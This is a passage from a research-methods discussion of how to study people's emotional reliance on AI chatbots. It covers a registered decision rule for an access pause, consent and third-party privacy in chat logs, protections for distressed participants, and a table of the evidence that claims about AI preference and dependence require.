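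A registered rule prevents researchers from choosing whichever reading they like. For this group, it might say:

- If the 95% range for the effect of the pause on distress lies entirely above zero, these people had underestimated how much they would mind.
- If the range includes zero and stays below 0.3 standard deviations, AI was probably easy to replace.
- If the range includes zero and extends beyond 0.3, the study can't tell.

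If 80 people fit this pattern, 40 in each half of the pause, the range would extend about 0.3 on either side of the estimate even with a good baseline. Unless the effect is large, the most likely result is "can't tell". Registering that possibility beforehand makes it harder to present an inconclusive result as evidence of denial.

The price list can help explain why some people say they would be lost without AI when their logs show little use. Someone who accepts $10 to go a week without it has probably exaggerated, although they may simply need the money. Someone who refuses $200 is more likely to be using an app the logs don't cover, or to have a rare but serious need for AI.

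Some people will end up in the wrong row by chance. Suppose the cut-off for high behavioural reliance is opening a chatbot after more than half of upsetting moments, and a woman does so 30% of the time in the long run. If she has seven upsetting moments in the first week, she has about a 13% chance of opening a chatbot after at least four of them and being wrongly classed as high. The four patterns are therefore better for comparing groups than for diagnosing an individual.

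The pause also cannot show whether any one person relies on AI, since nobody can spend the same week both with and without it. A participant who feels terrible on day ten may be missing a source of comfort, or may be upset about something unrelated to AI.

### Consent and the people in the chats

Participants should be able to consent separately to the questionnaires, the logs and the pause, because agreeing to a survey does not imply agreeing to share two years of conversations. They should also be able to withdraw from one part without losing payment for the others. They need to know from the start that researchers will ask for their logs, even though this may make some of them more guarded. Researchers can compare logs from before and during the study to see whether participants' use changed.

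Most people don't know what is in their own data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that exported ChatGPT files included names, phone numbers, email addresses, and uploaded PDFs and images. The researchers required only the conversations and explained the risks of donating. The study described here would need only times and labels, which participants could produce on their own computers and check before sending. Cheng and colleagues also received files of labels without conversation text.

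This also protects people who never agreed to take part. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may describe his drinking, his debts and his mother's illness. Researchers can't ask him for permission without telling him about the conversation. Removing his name may not hide who he is if he is the only vet in a small town. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) withholds even its survey answers about emotional conversations with chatbots, because the answers might identify other people.

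Some questions, such as whether a classifier's labels are right, do require reading the conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* had permission to publish excerpts from donated chats, but still analyzed them on local models, so that no conversation went to an outside AI company, and lightly reworded the passages it quoted. In a combined study, a small group of participants could agree to let human reviewers read selected conversations after details about other people had been removed.

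### Distress during the pause, and people who refuse it

A study designed to detect distress must be prepared for participants who are distressed. Researchers should not ask people who have recently been suicidal, or who use a chatbot to get through crises, to give up AI for a week. They should also check that the break won't delete a companion's history or cancel a subscription that the participant can't get back.

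In trials by Kirk and colleagues, participants had a button for reporting harm and ending a conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. But those trials gave people a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to how many would need help after losing one. During a pause in access, a similar button should restore it immediately. A very high distress rating should also alert a trained member of staff the same evening, including at weekends.

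People who stop early because of distress should keep the full payment. Otherwise someone who needs $200 for rent has a reason to endure a miserable week. Some participants might take the money and press the button on the first morning, which would make the price list less reliable, but the added safety justifies that risk, and researchers can count how often it happens. Early stoppers should stay in their assigned group for the analysis, because leaving them out would remove the people the pause upset most.

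Some people will refuse every offer on the price list, as some refused even the top offer in the hypothetical survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Raising the offer until they accept would put the most pressure on those who may have the most to lose, and a refusal is already informative. Researchers can ask for the reason, which might be a work deadline, a dislike of being paid to stop or fear of being alone at night. They can also keep sending these people prompts and collecting their logs, and ask extra questions if an outage interrupts their access.

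The pause results apply only to people who accepted the pause. Suppose ten of the 26 strongly reliant participants refuse. If the other 16 cope well, the study shows that reliant people who are willing to stop can manage a week, but it does not show how the ten would have felt. The report should therefore give the weighted share who refused next to the effect of the pause.

### Judging published claims

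Few published studies will combine all these measures, and many claims don't need them. A claim about what people prefer needs less evidence than a claim about cause. A causal claim has to specify which AI it is about and what that AI is being compared with. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones, so it supports a claim about the effects of a chatbot's manner. To show that using chatbots at all creates dependence, a trial would need a group that didn't use one.

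| Published claim | Least evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Many people prefer AI" | A percentage from a representative sample who chose between AI and a specific human alternative, for a stated purpose, with "both" and "neither" available. If the claim is about behaviour, also a record of choices made when both were available. | A poll of a product's own users, or a choice between AI and "a human" |
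| "Use is rising" | The same question or classifier, applied to the same population on at least two dates, with people counted separately from messages. | Two surveys with different wording, or more messages on a service that has gained users |
| "Users are dependent" | For the same people, repeated turning to AI when upset, together with distress or a lack of good alternatives when it is unavailable. The share of users needs weights if the study over-sampled. A clinical claim also needs impaired control or harm. | Hours of use, a high price for giving up AI, or a total score that mixes emotional and practical need |
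| "AI causes dependence" | Random assignment to using a chatbot or not, or to different amounts of use, with dependence measured before, after and once access ends. | A correlation between time and dependence, or distress among people who already used AI |
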